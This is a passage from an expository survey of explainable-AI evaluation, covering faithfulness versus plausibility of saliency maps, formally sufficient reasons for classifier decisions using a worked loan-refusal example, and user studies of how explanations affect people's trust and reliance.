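|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Token F1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Pointing game | Miss | Hit |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.0 | 0.5 |

The copy scores higher on every measure of coherence but lower on both measures of faithfulness. If the classifier had given "Iran" no weight, the copy would have scored perfectly on all five. The correlation between coherence and faithfulness therefore depends on how far the model uses the same clues as the annotators, and a correlation found for one model may not hold for another.

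Dembinsky and colleagues conclude from earlier work that faithfulness and plausibility need not correlate. They ran no experiments of their own and leave the question of when metrics agree or conflict to future research. The image classifiers in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* do provide some direct evidence that faithfulness and plausibility can diverge.

### The missing premise

Suppose an expert would judge an x-ray by the shadow on the left lung, and the explanation highlights the same shadow. This overlap is evidence of a good explanation only if the model judges x-rays the way the expert does, and an overlap score doesn't test that.

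Researchers tend to take a model's accuracy as evidence that it reached its answers in the intended way. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, comparisons with a reference rest on this assumption. The assumption is wrong for a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, which works as long as only one of the animals is photographed in snow. Nauta and colleagues point out that an explanation highlighting the snow scores badly against an outline of the animal, although it describes this poor classifier correctly. A model may also use a valid clue that the annotators didn't think of, and its faithful explanations will then score lower too.

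High scores can also mislead, because some saliency maps look much like the output of an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues, who noted this resemblance, tested in 2018 whether saliency maps depend on what the model has learned. They replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random numbers, which destroys what it learned, and produced the maps again. Some of the maps barely changed, so they could not have been showing why the trained classifier gave its answers.

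Researchers run this check by randomising all the weights at once or one layer at a time, then measuring how similar the old and new maps are. In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on data with shuffled labels. A large network can memorise random labels, but it learns nothing that helps with new pictures, so its maps should look different from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

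A map can fail these checks and still score well on overlap. If a method traces the outlines in a photograph of a bird, many of the pixels it highlights will lie inside the box that an annotator drew around the bird, whether the model's weights are trained or random. Dembinsky and colleagues mention that an explanation that always points at the centre of the image also scores well. This happens because people usually put the subject of a photograph in the middle. Anyone who reports an overlap score should therefore also report the scores of an edge detector and a central blob on the same images.

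Passing the randomisation check is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it. A faithful map has to change when the model's weights change, but a map that changes could be wrong both before and after.

### When agreement is evidence

Overlap scores are still useful once someone has established by other means that the explanations are faithful, because overlap with human rationales then measures the model. From an IoU of 0.33 on the film review, a developer would learn that the classifier uses something people wouldn't, and could see from the explanation that it was the word "Iran". Nauta and colleagues excluded this use from their review because a researcher who checks whether a model is right for the right reasons is testing the model and assumes the explanation is faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues similarly recommend considering faithfulness first and plausibility later, as an aid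 to understanding.

Agreement can also be evidence of faithfulness, depending on how the explanation method fails. Suppose we are 80% sure, from other tests, that a classifier recognises birds by looking at the bird. A faithful saliency map then has an 80% chance of highlighting the bird. If unfaithful maps are random and highlight the bird 10% of the time, agreement multiplies the odds that the map is faithful by 8. If unfaithful maps trace outlines and highlight the bird 90% of the time, agreement multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, which makes it slight evidence against faithfulness.

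It is hard to establish faithfulness separately. Some text classifiers consist of a selector that picks out words and a predictor that gives an answer from those words alone. Researchers generally accept the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor has no other input. Jacovi and Goldberg show that such an explanation can still mislead. In their version of the film review, developers have trained the selector to imitate human rationales. The selector chooses a label because of "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the predictor. That word might be a weak clue in general, since people also write that they were not disappointed. But if the selector only passes it on after finding a stronger clue, the predictor learns to treat it as a strong one. The reader sees a sensible word that the predictor did use, but doesn't see that the selector chose it because of "Iran".

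Jacovi and Goldberg also looked for signs that highlights carry information no reader would notice. They gave a separate classifier only the positions of the highlighted words and had it predict the original model's decision. On IMDB film reviews, it scored 69% with the highlights of one well-known design and 54% with those of another, where random guessing would score 50%. They argue that the accepted standard of faithfulness doesn't rule out predictors using this hidden signal, but they don't claim that the predictors did use it.

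### Coherence with what the model does next

The highlight "disappointed" would meet the accepted standard of faithfulness, and human annotators could approve of it, but it would still leave the reader with the wrong idea about the model. Jacovi and colleagues judge an explanation by the idea of the model that the reader forms from it. They call that idea coherent as long as the model's later behaviour doesn't contradict it. For example, if someone hides a ball under a cup, the theory that the ball still exists is coherent because lifting the cup doesn't contradict it.

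Jacovi and colleagues deliberately leave faithfulness out of this definition. They consider it useful, because an accurate explanation helps the reader form a lasting picture, but not necessary. They argue that an explanation short enough to read is unlikely to be completely faithful to a complex model. People also regularly accept each other's explanations without any guarantee that they are correct. Readers can look for contradictions, and if a reasonable search finds none, the explanation is correct enough. The length of that search is the reader's "budget", which Jacovi and colleagues say society or regulators should set.

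Suppose a reader sees "disappointed that it's so short" highlighted in an explanation of the film-review classifier and concludes that the classifier responds to complaints. Suppose this is right for 99 reviews in 100, but the remaining one praises a film and mentions Iran, and the classifier wrongly calls it negative. A reader who checks 20 random reviews has an 82% chance (0.99 to the power of 20) of finding no contradiction and would then call the explanation a success. The reader would have to check about 300 reviews to reduce that chance to 5%.

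But a reader can do it in one step by deleting the complaint. The remaining text, "Interesting movie about the history of Iran", still scores 0.5, so the classifier still labels the review negative. This is the comprehensiveness test done by hand. Jacovi and colleagues recommend that readers change the causes named in an explanation and see what happens, and they argue that existing measures of explanation quality capture coherence in their sense. So their standard and the usual tests of faithfulness give the same result on this example, provided that the reader can run the model again, which a refused loan applicant usually can't.

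Their standard works less well when the reader wants to know which factors a model used, not just what it will do. Nauta and colleagues cite a theoretical result that for any classifier, one can construct another with the same outputs on all the data but completely different explanation maps, so a reader could not tell from the outputs which of the two is in use.

Suppose everyone who applies to our lender with large savings also lives in one postcode. An applicant told "we refused you because of your postcode" could predict the lender's decisions as well as one told about the savings, and no real application would contradict the postcode explanation. That explanation would count as a success, but it would still break the US rule that lenders must report the factors they actually scored.

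Jacovi and colleagues say that an explanation should not describe events incorrectly. They make an allowance for uncertainty, when nobody has the ground truth to compare the explanation with. This lender has the formula, so it can check whether the formula includes postcode.

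## Explanations that are logically correct and still not accepted

An explanation is logically correct if the reasons it gives provably guarantee the model's output. This is a much stricter standard than a good score on a faithfulness test. For example, a lender that has its own formula can prove which facts about an applicant were enough to settle the decision, but a refused applicant can still find those reasons absurd.

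### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of facts about a case that guarantees the model's output whatever the other inputs are. It must also be minimal, which means that the guarantee fails if we remove any of the facts. Darwiche and Hirth defined the term for yes-or-no classifiers in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020). Other researchers call the same thing an abductive explanation or, after a term in logic, a prime-implicant explanation. In symbols, the inputs in a set X are enough to explain why a model f gave case v the output c if

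$$\forall x:\quad \bigwedge_{i \in X} (x_i = v_i) \;\rightarrow\; f(x) = c$$

In words, every possible case x that matches v on the inputs in X also gets the output c.

*Formal Abductive Explanations for Navigating Mental Health Help-Seeking and Diversity* (2026) gives a simple procedure for finding one. Start with all the facts about the case and try to drop them one at a time. If some other case with the remaining facts gets a different output, put the fact back. Our refused applicant has a steady job, no earlier loan and savings above 10,000, so there are three facts to try:

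1. Drop the job. Someone with no earlier loan and high savings scores −0.5 with a job and −1.5 without one. The lender refuses both, so the job can go.
2. Drop the missing loan. Someone with high savings, a job and an earlier loan scores 1.5, and the lender approves. The missing loan has to stay.
3. Drop the savings. Someone with no earlier loan, a job and small savings scores 1.0, and the lender approves. The savings have to stay.

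The result is "no earlier loan and savings above 10,000", which is the only sufficient reason for this applicant's refusal. Changing the savings alone would have reversed the decision, so a reason that omits them can't guarantee the refusal. Unless the lender changes the formula, any logically correct explanation it gives must include the part that the applicant finds odd.

For other applicants, more than one explanation is logically correct. If someone has no job, no earlier loan and high savings, any two of these facts guarantee a refusal. Dropping the savings first leaves "no job and no earlier loan", which hardly anyone would question. If we drop the job first instead, the explanation becomes "no earlier loan and high savings", which gives high savings as a reason for refusal.

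Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) pair sufficient reasons with contrastive explanations in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*. A contrastive explanation answers "why not?" with a minimal set of inputs that could reverse the output if they took other values. Every sufficient reason shares at least one input with every contrastive explanation. Our applicant has two contrastive explanations, the loan alone and the savings alone, so the sufficient reason must include both inputs.

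We can check eight possible applicants by hand, but 65 yes-or-no facts allow about 37 billion billion combinations. Researchers therefore translate the model into logical formulas and give them to a solver, which either finds a case that keeps the remaining facts but gets a different output or proves that none exists. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, finding a sufficient reason took an average of 2 milliseconds for lists of if-then rules, 80 for sets of decision trees and 196 for simplified neural networks. These models were small, and the largest networks had 122 units in their hidden layers.

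Yu and colleagues also tested the popular explanation methods LIME and SHAP against this standard. They treated the inputs whose weights favoured the output as each method's stated reason. On the neural networks, those inputs guaranteed the output 8% of the time for LIME and 59% for SHAP. The test is harsh on LIME, which comes with no such guarantee, but it shows that we can infer little from a list of important inputs about which inputs were enough to produce the output.

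### Who could have applied

A sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of inputs, including combinations that no real person has. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2021) gives the example of two drugs that doctors never prescribe together. The reason "The patient took drug A and did not take drug B" is needlessly long, because taking drug A already implies not taking drug B. Gorji and Rubin treat the model's output as undefined for impossible cases, so these cases can't count against a reason.

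The refused applicant's sufficient reason depends on which other applicants could exist:

| Known fact about applicants | Sufficient reason for the refusal |
|---|---|
| None | No earlier loan and high savings |
| Nobody with high savings has had a loan | High savings |
| Everyone without an earlier loan has high savings | No earlier loan |
| Both of these facts | Either one alone |

In the second row, the only person with high savings whom the lender would approve has a job and an earlier loan, and no such person exists. High savings therefore guarantee a refusal. This explanation is half as long as the original, and it has lost the half that the applicant would have accepted. In the third row, the only approved applicant without an earlier loan would have had small savings, and that person doesn't exist either, so the explanation no longer needs the savings. (US rules might still require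 the lender to mention them in its letter.)

The formula and the applicant are the same in every row. Researchers use "background knowledge" to mean facts about which applicants exist, but coherence depends on what the reader believes. Adding true background knowledge can make an explanation either more or less coherent.

Gorji and Rubin's example has the same effect, though they discuss only the length of the explanation. In it, a company uses a classifier to choose recent graduates for interview from the courses they took. The classifier selects a student who took Probability and AI but not Logic or Knowledge Representation. The only sufficient reason is that the student took Probability, took AI and did not take Logic. Probability is a prerequisite for AI, so this background knowledge shortens the reason to taking AI and not taking Logic. An employer would probably have found the Probability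 course a sensible thing to mention. The shortened reason is strange but correct, since the classifier rejects a student who took Logic, Probability and AI.

Gorji and Rubin compute these reasons by replacing the decision φ with the formula κ → φ, where κ describes the cases that can exist. They prove that every sufficient reason found without this background knowledge contains one found with it, so adding the knowledge never makes the shortest reason longer. Facts that guarantee an output for all conceivable cases also guarantee it for the cases that can exist, and some of those facts may then be unnecessary. The alternative formula κ ∧ φ makes the reasons as long as they can be, because it treats impossible cases as counterexamples.

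They compared the options on a decision tree built from the records of 6,945 patients to predict recovery after a head injury. For one patient, the tree's path to its prediction had five conditions. The sufficient reason without background knowledge had four, two of which were that the patient was not in the sixth or seventh age group. Adding the constraint that each patient belongs to exactly one age group also allowed the solver to give a reason with three conditions, one of which was that the patient was in the first group. With κ ∧ φ, the reason also listed the age groups and other categories to which the patient did not belong.

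The three-condition reason is shorter but covers fewer patients than the four-condition one. Gorji and Rubin return both, because choosing between them would require assuming what readers prefer.

### How much shorter the reasons get

Yu and colleagues extracted background knowledge from 62 versions of 24 public datasets. Their program searches the training data for if-then rules without exceptions, such as "if someone is a husband, then he is married". It finds an average of about 2,000 rules per dataset. The table gives the average number of facts in the shortest sufficient reason, before and after adding the rules.

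| Dataset | Rule lists | Decision trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (adult) | 7.46 → 3.65 | 5.02 → 2.84 | 7.51 → 3.00 |
| Reoffending (compas) | 5.65 → 3.74 | 3.91 → 3.09 | 4.40 → 2.79 |
| Lending | 5.30 → 4.30 | 1.99 → 1.80 | 4.36 → 2.49 |
| Reoffending (recidivism) | 9.51 → 5.58 | 6.04 → 4.04 | 7.01 → 4.01 |

In the most extreme cases, a reason shrank from 17 facts to 2. Contrastive explanations grew, sometimes from 1 input to 14 or more, because many of the short ones had described people who can't exist. For example, if nobody with high savings has had a loan, then telling an applicant with high savings that "with an earlier loan you would have been approved" assumes a combination that can't occur.

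The rules held for more than 99% of cases outside the training data, but a proof that relies on a rule does not hold for someone who is an exception to it. Yu and colleagues therefore also compute which rules each reason depends on, so that a reader can examine them. An applicant given the reason "no earlier loan" could ask to see the rule that everyone without an earlier loan has high savings, and might know someone who disproves it.

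Background knowledge also changes how other methods score. On the neural networks, the share of SHAP explanations that guaranteed the output rose from 59% to 95% when impossible counterexamples were excluded, even though the models and explanations were the same.

### Reasons the model never used

Without background knowledge, a sufficient reason can't include an input that the model ignores. Changing that input never changes the output, so the solver always drops it. This is no longer guaranteed when background knowledge is added.

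Suppose the lender's application form also asks for a postcode, and everyone in our applicant's postcode has high savings and no earlier loan. If the solver first checks whether it can drop savings and loan history, it can drop both and return the postcode as the sufficient reason. This reason is logically correct but not faithful, because the formula doesn't use postcodes.

Yu and colleagues give a stranger case. A model approves anyone who meets at least two of three conditions, a, b and c, and an applicant meets a and b but not c. Without background knowledge, the only sufficient reason for the approval is that the applicant meets a and b. But if we know that everyone who fails c meets a and b, then "fails c" is also a sufficient reason for approval, even though failing c can only count against an applicant.

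Their proof that background knowledge shortens sufficient reasons suggests a way to avoid this. The proof starts from a reason found without background knowledge and uses that knowledge only to remove facts from it. If the lender did the same, it would start from the missing loan and the savings, so the postcode could never enter the explanation.

### Failing to follow and failing to believe

Yu and colleagues define interpretability as conciseness, and their experiments measure length, correctness and computing time. But people can reject an explanation either because they can't follow it or because they follow it and don't believe it. Shortening the explanation mainly helps with the first problem.

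Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) separate these problems in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*. They call a model comprehensible if people make few mistakes when applying it to new cases. Their other two terms, justifiable and plausible, are close to what we have called coherent and acceptable.

Their definition of comprehensibility suggests a test. We could describe a few other applicants to the person who was refused and ask which ones the lender would refuse. Someone who answers correctly and still rejects the explanation has understood it, so a shorter version is unlikely to help.

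A short reason can also be hard to follow, because the reader has to work out the steps it omits. One of Gorji and Rubin's examples is a finished game of noughts and crosses in which X has won with the top row. The sufficient reason the solver gives for the classifier's answer is that the centre, middle-right and bottom-middle squares are empty and O holds the bottom-right corner. It doesn't mention X's row. O can't have won through that corner, because every line through it contains an empty square. A line elsewhere would take O at least four moves in total, and the board has too few filled squares for that. The game can't be a draw either, because some squares are empty, so X must have won.

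Mathematicians have long debated whether a proof is enough if nobody can take it in. In 1976 Appel and Haken proved that four colours suffice for every map. They later wrote that some colleagues were "rather dismayed" by the length of the computations. *Revisiting ‘The New 4CT Problem’* describes the traditional view that a proof convinces anyone who understands it and is surveyable, meaning that a person can take it in as a whole. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the new proof had a gap, which a computer experiment filled, and Secco and Pereira (2017) examine the dispute over proofs and experiments that followed. Thomas, in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, still described the result as "not yet fully understood". More recent work often supplies separate texts for the computer and the reader. When OpenAI announced ten results by its model Astra in August 2026, it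 released a 249-page manuscript along with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI published many more manuscripts in October, again often with Lean proofs. A successful Lean check shows that a proof is valid, but people still need the manuscript to learn why the theorem is true. The refused applicant's problem is different, because the lender's proof takes only three easy steps.

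*The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026) tests whether people can follow explanations produced by logic programs. Participants studied examples with explanations, such as a cactus with a list of attributes, and then classified six new cases without explanations. One group saw full explanations, while the others saw versions that merged details into clusters, removed details, or did both. Participants also rated how useful the explanations were and how much effort it took to memorise them. Someone who found the explanations absurd could still classify every case correctly, so the classification test measures only whether people understood the explanations. Any evidence that they believed them has to come from the usefulness ratings.

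### When people prefer the longer rule

Fürnkranz and colleagues measured acceptance directly by showing people pairs of machine-learned rules and asking which was more plausible. Usually, one rule was short and the other was long, and they covered a similar number of cases. For example, the short rule in one pair classified a mushroom as edible if it smells of anise, while the long rule classified it as edible if it has broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores.

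In the first experiment, 258 people made 1,002 judgements about four subjects. The rank correlation between rule length and plausibility, which can range from −1 to 1, was 0.37 for mushrooms and 0.20 for the quality of life in cities. It was close to zero for traffic accidents and films. Shorter rules were not rated more plausible on any of the four subjects.

Some of this preference may come from misreading "and". If you invite "friends and colleagues" to a party, you invite both groups. Some people may have read the rules the same way and thought that each extra condition made a rule cover more cases. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with a new group, using test questions to screen out people who made this mistake. The correlation disappeared for cities but only fell to 0.28 for mushrooms. The new questions also raised the failure rate in the mushroom quiz from 13% to 44%,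 so the second group may have differed from the first in other ways.

Another possible explanation is relevance. Fürnkranz and colleagues asked other participants how relevant each property or condition was. For mushrooms, a rule's plausibility had a correlation of 0.27 with the relevance of its most relevant property, but −0.11 with the average relevance of its properties. So one convincing property can apparently make a rule plausible even if the rule also contains irrelevant ones, and a longer rule is more likely to include a convincing property.

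If this applies to loan refusals, the applicant should find "no earlier loan and high savings" easier to accept than "high savings" alone, because they already think that a borrowing record matters. But the participants judged claims about mushrooms and cities, and people may not judge explanations of a model's decision in the same way.

Two older studies that Fürnkranz and colleagues describe suggest that the effect of length depends on what readers already know. In 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson had 100 students compare models. The students found larger models easier to understand when they knew the subject (labour) and smaller ones easier when they didn't (contact lenses). In 1993, Kononenko found that medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short. The experts preferred a list showing how much each fact about the patient counted for or against the conclusion.

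A sufficient reason is open to the same complaint, because it leaves out every fact that isn't needed to guarantee the decision. The refused applicant's steady job added a full point to the score, but it doesn't appear in "no earlier loan and high savings". The applicant might reasonably wonder whether the lender considered it.

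## Trust when explanation and belief disagree

A doctor who finds an AI system's explanation absurd has to decide what to do about the system. The model may be reading x-rays in the wrong way, or the explanation may misdescribe a model that reads them well. Fürnkranz and colleagues asked people only whether rules sounded plausible, but other researchers have measured how an explanation's plausibility affects people's trust in the model.

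### Butterflies and chest x-rays

Han and colleagues recruited 22 computer science students and 22 doctors, and asked them to imagine helping a company or regulator decide which image classifiers to recommend. Participants first classified each image themselves. They then saw an explanation of a classifier's answer, made up of a highlighted region and an F-score, the share of nearby cases in which a simple stand-in behaves like the classifier. Finally, they rated the classifier on a five-point scale from "reject the model" (−2) to "recommend the model" (2).

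The researchers told participants that each image came with a different classifier and that every classifier was 97% accurate, but none of the classifiers existed. Each task had four images, one for every combination of high or low F-score and sensible or irrelevant highlight. The effect of coherence is a person's trust after a sensible highlight minus their trust after an irrelevant one with a similar F-score. The effect of faithfulness is calculated in the same way, by comparing trust after high and low F-scores.

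In the main task, participants had to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung on a chest x-ray, which doctors learn to do in medical school and most students can't do. Two butterfly tasks served as controls. In the first, participants had to tell male monarchs from females. The researchers taught only the students what to look for, which made them the experts. If the results depended on knowing the subject, the two groups' results should be reversed. In the second, participants had to tell monarchs from viceroys, a similar species. The researchers taught everyone what to look for, so the two groups should behave alike.

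The table shows the average effects on trust for the two tasks in which only one group knew the subject. An asterisk marks the results that Han and colleagues count as statistically significant.

| Task and group | Coherence, high F-score | Coherence, low F-score | Faithfulness, sensible highlight | Faithfulness, irrelevant highlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, doctors (experts) | 1.81* | 1.11* | 0.82 | 0.11 |
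| X-rays, students | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Butterfly sex, students (experts) | 1.50* | 1.05* | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Butterfly sex, doctors | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80* |

The groups did swap places, with coherence making a large difference to doctors judging x-rays and to students judging butterflies. In the monarch and viceroy task, where everyone was an expert, coherence raised trust by 0.95 to 1.63 points in both groups, while faithfulness made almost no difference. A short lesson about wings was apparently enough to make students respond like experts, so the effect doesn't require years of professional experience.

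Han and colleagues ran 36 significance tests. With a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, about two would come out significant by luck, so they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. That gives a threshold of about 0.0014, but the paper reports 0.0001. This is probably a slip, because the asterisks in the paper fit 0.0014. At 0.0001, the doctors' result of 1.11 would no longer be significant. The appendix also lists the same two test statistics for the doctors' x-ray results and for one group's results on monarchs and viceroys, although the average effects differ, so one of those pairs may be a copying error.

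The effect of 0.82 missed the corrected threshold (p = 0.0026), but it is nearly half the size of the largest coherence effect. With so few doctors, the experiment can't show that they ignored faithfulness. They may well have considered the F-score when the highlight made sense to them, and rejected the model regardless of the F-score when it didn't.

Direct comparisons between doctors and students provide even weaker evidence. On x-rays, the two groups differed significantly when the explanation was both faithful and coherent and when it was neither. When it had only one of these properties, the average differences were about as large (0.81 and 0.91 points) but not significant.

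### Do laypeople follow faithfulness?

Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness. Only one of the four comparisons in the table that test this is significant, an effect of 0.80 among doctors who knew nothing about butterflies. Among students, who are laypeople in the ordinary sense, the effects for x-rays were 0.32 and 0.09. The students' comments support the conclusion better than their scores do. One wrote that they had used the F-score for the lungs because they couldn't tell whether the highlighted region was correct.

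It is also unclear whose answers these averages include. According to the paper, the analysis kept only laypeople who had misclassified all four images. Someone guessing between two options would do that one time in sixteen, so we would expect one or two of the 22 students to remain. But the students' x-ray averages match whole numbers divided by 22, which suggests that the researchers excluded nobody. If so, the group may include students who knew how to read the x-rays.

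Suppose laypeople do trust a model more when its explanation has a high F-score. Han and colleagues write that laypeople "correctly focus on explanation faithfulness", but a bad model can also have a faithful explanation. If a student can't tell whether the highlighted patch of lung is the right one, they learn almost nothing about the model from an accurate report that it used that patch. The student could still have a reason to recommend the model, since a company might prefer one that other people can inspect, but this is a reason to value the explanation and would apply equally to a bad model.

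In this experiment, "following faithfulness" also meant following an F-score that the researchers had explained beforehand and printed next to the picture. Readers of real explanations rarely get such a score. The experiment doesn't show what laypeople would do without one if they also couldn't judge the highlight themselves.

### How much should an expert care about coherence?

Han and colleagues suggest that experts have a cognitive bias, because they judge whether an explanation fits their knowledge without first checking that it is faithful. We can test this claim by working out how an unbiased doctor would respond.

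Suppose a doctor is 80% sure that a model examines the lung, and thinks there is a 20% chance that it relies on a label printed on the film. A faithful highlight shows whichever of these the model uses. An unfaithful highlight is equally likely to fall on the lung or the label, whatever the model uses. Bayes' theorem then gives the following probabilities that the model examines the lung:

| Chance that the highlight is faithful | After seeing the lung highlighted | After seeing the label highlighted | Difference |
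|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 9% | 90 points |
| 50% | 92% | 57% | 35 points |
| 5% | 82% | 78% | 3 points |

An unbiased doctor should therefore care a great deal about coherence when the explanation is probably faithful. The effect of 1.81 for explanations with a high F-score is no evidence of bias, because a faithful highlight in the wrong place is an excellent reason to reject a model. The evidence of bias is the 1.11. If the highlight almost certainly misdescribes the model, it should hardly matter whether it falls on the lung. The doctors did respond less to coherence when the F-score was low, but nowhere near as much less as the table suggests. (Trust scores aren't probabilities, so we can't expect an exact match.)

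More charitably, some of the doctors may not have trusted the F-score, which they had only just learned about. A doctor who thinks any highlight has an even chance of being faithful, whatever the F-score, belongs in the middle row and should respond equally strongly to both kinds of explanation. One doctor wrote that the heat maps mattered more than "any F value stats". That could be a bias or a considered doubt about an unfamiliar measure, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two. It would have helped to ask the doctors what they thought a score of 0.05 meant.

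Outside the experiment, there is less reason to call it bias when people judge an explanation by what they already know. A doctor usually sees a highlighted x-ray without any measure of faithfulness, and can't rerun the model with different weights or with parts of the image removed. Often the doctor can only check whether the highlight makes medical sense. As with the bird classifier, agreement with prior knowledge means little unless the explanation method is usually faithful, which someone else has to test.

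Han and colleagues recommend teaching users about their biases and developing simple measures of faithfulness. The second seems more promising, provided people also get a reason to believe the measure. A lecture on bias that only taught doctors to ignore implausible highlights would make them worse at noticing faulty models.

### When people can see how accurate a model is

The participants in that experiment could not check the model's accuracy themselves. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust and Perceived System Accuracy*, showed 60 students a simulated classifier's answers for 40 pictures of cats and dogs. Anyone can tell a cat from a dog, so the students could count the mistakes. The classifier was right 95% of the time for half of the students and 70% for the other half.

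Within each half, some students saw no explanations, some saw "strong" ones that highlighted features such as eyes and ears, and some saw "weak" ones that highlighted background or nondescript patches of fur. The researchers drew the highlights by hand and revised them until test viewers agreed on which were good. The students then predicted whether the same system would correctly classify each of 50 new pictures, and estimated its accuracy as a percentage.

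At both levels of accuracy, students who had seen weak explanations expected more mistakes on the new pictures than students who had seen strong explanations or none. The type of explanation accounted for about 29% of the variation in how far these predictions differed from the accuracy the students had seen. For the direct estimates, it accounted for 13%, and only the difference between weak explanations and none was significant.

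Strong explanations did not raise perceived accuracy above its level without an explanation. This makes sense if, as Yang and his colleagues assume, people expect an AI to decide as they would unless they learn otherwise. A student who already supposes that the system looks at a dog's ears and snout learns little from a highlight on the ears, but learns something new from a highlight on the trees behind the dog.

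Nourani and colleagues say that weak explanations led the students to underestimate the system. That is true for the direct question, but less clear for the new pictures. Someone who thinks a system recognises dogs by the trees behind them has good reason to expect mistakes when the next dog is on a sofa. There was no real classifier, so there was no true answer about how it would have done on the new pictures. The students may have guessed sensibly how the system would generalise, based on explanations the researchers had invented.

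The researchers point out that a real model might rely on a patch of grass, and *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) notes that even accurate explanations can clash with readers' expectations. A developer who honestly explains a model that works well for strange reasons could therefore lose users they would have kept by explaining nothing.

### When distrust is the right response

The students' reaction to strange explanations may have made them too pessimistic about a good classifier, but it can also protect people from a bad one. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) tested this with a model that predicts whether a defendant is too risky to release on bail. The model used race and gender, which law students most wanted it to leave out, and ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates, which they most wanted it to use.

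The researchers then asked 41 of the law students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Each student saw either the model or one of three explanations. Each explanation matched the model's decisions on at least 97% of test cases.

| What the student saw | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
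| Explanation with none of these four factors | 70% |
| Explanation with jail terms and missed court dates only | 88% |

Leaving out race and gender raised trust far more than adding the factors that the students approved of. In their written reasons, students also mostly referred to whether race and gender appeared. Each group had only about ten students, who each answered one yes-or-no question, so one person could change a percentage by about ten points. But the gap between 10% and 70% is too wide for one or two people to explain.

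Students who saw race and gender in the explanation were right not to trust the model, judging by what students thought of it when they saw it directly. The others mistakenly trusted it because their explanation contained nothing they objected to. Prior beliefs were the same in every group, and they did not mislead students when the explanation named the factors the model used.

These law students also objected on different grounds from the students who saw trees highlighted behind a dog. Someone can believe that race predicts missed court dates in the data and still think a court must not use it. Lakkaraju and Bastani asked participants which factors were relevant and which the model should omit, so their results combine doubts that a factor is predictive with objections to using it.

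### What people say they prefer

These experiments used explanations that were clearly sensible or clearly strange. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025) had people rank six explanations that were all meant to be reasonable. They analysed answers from 698 people, each of whom read about one AI decision, such as a refused loan, a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation. One explanation listed all the causes of the decision, while others compared the person with someone else or with their own past, or described what would have changed the outcome.

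Overall, people ranked the complete list of causes highest, but in the loan scenario they preferred an explanation of what would have got them the loan, or a comparison with a successful applicant. When asked to explain their rankings, 135 people (19.3%) mentioned particular factors they considered important or unnecessary. Ahn and colleagues take this as evidence that people favour explanations they can readily accept given what they already believe.

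The comments suggest this, but the survey didn't test it. The researchers did not record people's beliefs beforehand or vary how well the explanations fitted them. They found the pattern in free-text answers, and four in five participants wrote nothing of the kind. Participants also had no decision to make, and the researchers assumed that the explanations were accurate.

In these comments, people often mentioned browsing history when judging film recommendations, and employment and income when judging the refused loan. They mentioned particular factors least often in the medical scenarios. This fits the results from Han and colleagues, since someone who knows little about a subject has few beliefs that an explanation could contradict.

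One participant wrote about the loan that "income matters." Our refused applicant thinks so too. The explanation "your income is low" would probably satisfy them both, even though the lender's formula doesn't use income.

### Trust, reliance and better decisions

If the applicant believes this reply, they might take a better-paid job, apply again and be surprised by a second refusal. They would have trusted the explanation, acted on it and made a bad decision as a result. Researchers need to measure three things separately: stated trust (what people say about a system), reliance (whether they act on its output) and decision quality (whether they make better decisions than they would have without it).

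Han and colleagues, and Lakkaraju and Bastani, measured stated trust, while Nourani and colleagues measured beliefs about accuracy and Ahn and colleagues measured preferences. These measures may be poor guides to what people do. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people who trusted the system more used its explanations more often, but differences in trust accounted for only about 7% of the variation in use. Physicians in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) ranked a language model's output first for reliance in only 58% of the cases where they had preferred its reasoning.

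In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) measured confidence, reliance and something close to decision quality in the same experiment. They asked 124 people to label short news extracts as left, centre or right and to rate their confidence. Participants then saw a label and written explanation from GPT-4o, a language model, and answered again. Each person did this for three articles, giving 372 pairs of answers. The researchers compared the answers with the political leaning that AllSides, a media bias rating website, assigns to each article's publisher.

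| | AI matched the publisher label (184 answers) | AI differed from it (188 answers) | All 372 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 68% → 76% | 55% → 68% | 61% → 72% |
| Matched the publisher label | 68% → 76% | 26% → 18% | 47% → 47% |

People relied on the AI whether or not it matched the publisher label. As many answers moved to the publisher label as away from it (19 each), so the AI produced no net gain. But people's confidence rose by almost half a point on a seven-point scale, and it rose as much when the AI's label differed from the publisher's as when it matched, so confidence alone would have wrongly suggested that the AI had helped.

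Longer explanations seemed more persuasive. People changed 37 of 186 answers after a three-point explanation and 14 of 186 after a single sentence. But for 8 of the 60 articles, the AI also gave a different label with the longer explanation, so the two groups didn't always receive the same advice. When the researchers left those articles out, people still changed more answers after the longer explanations.

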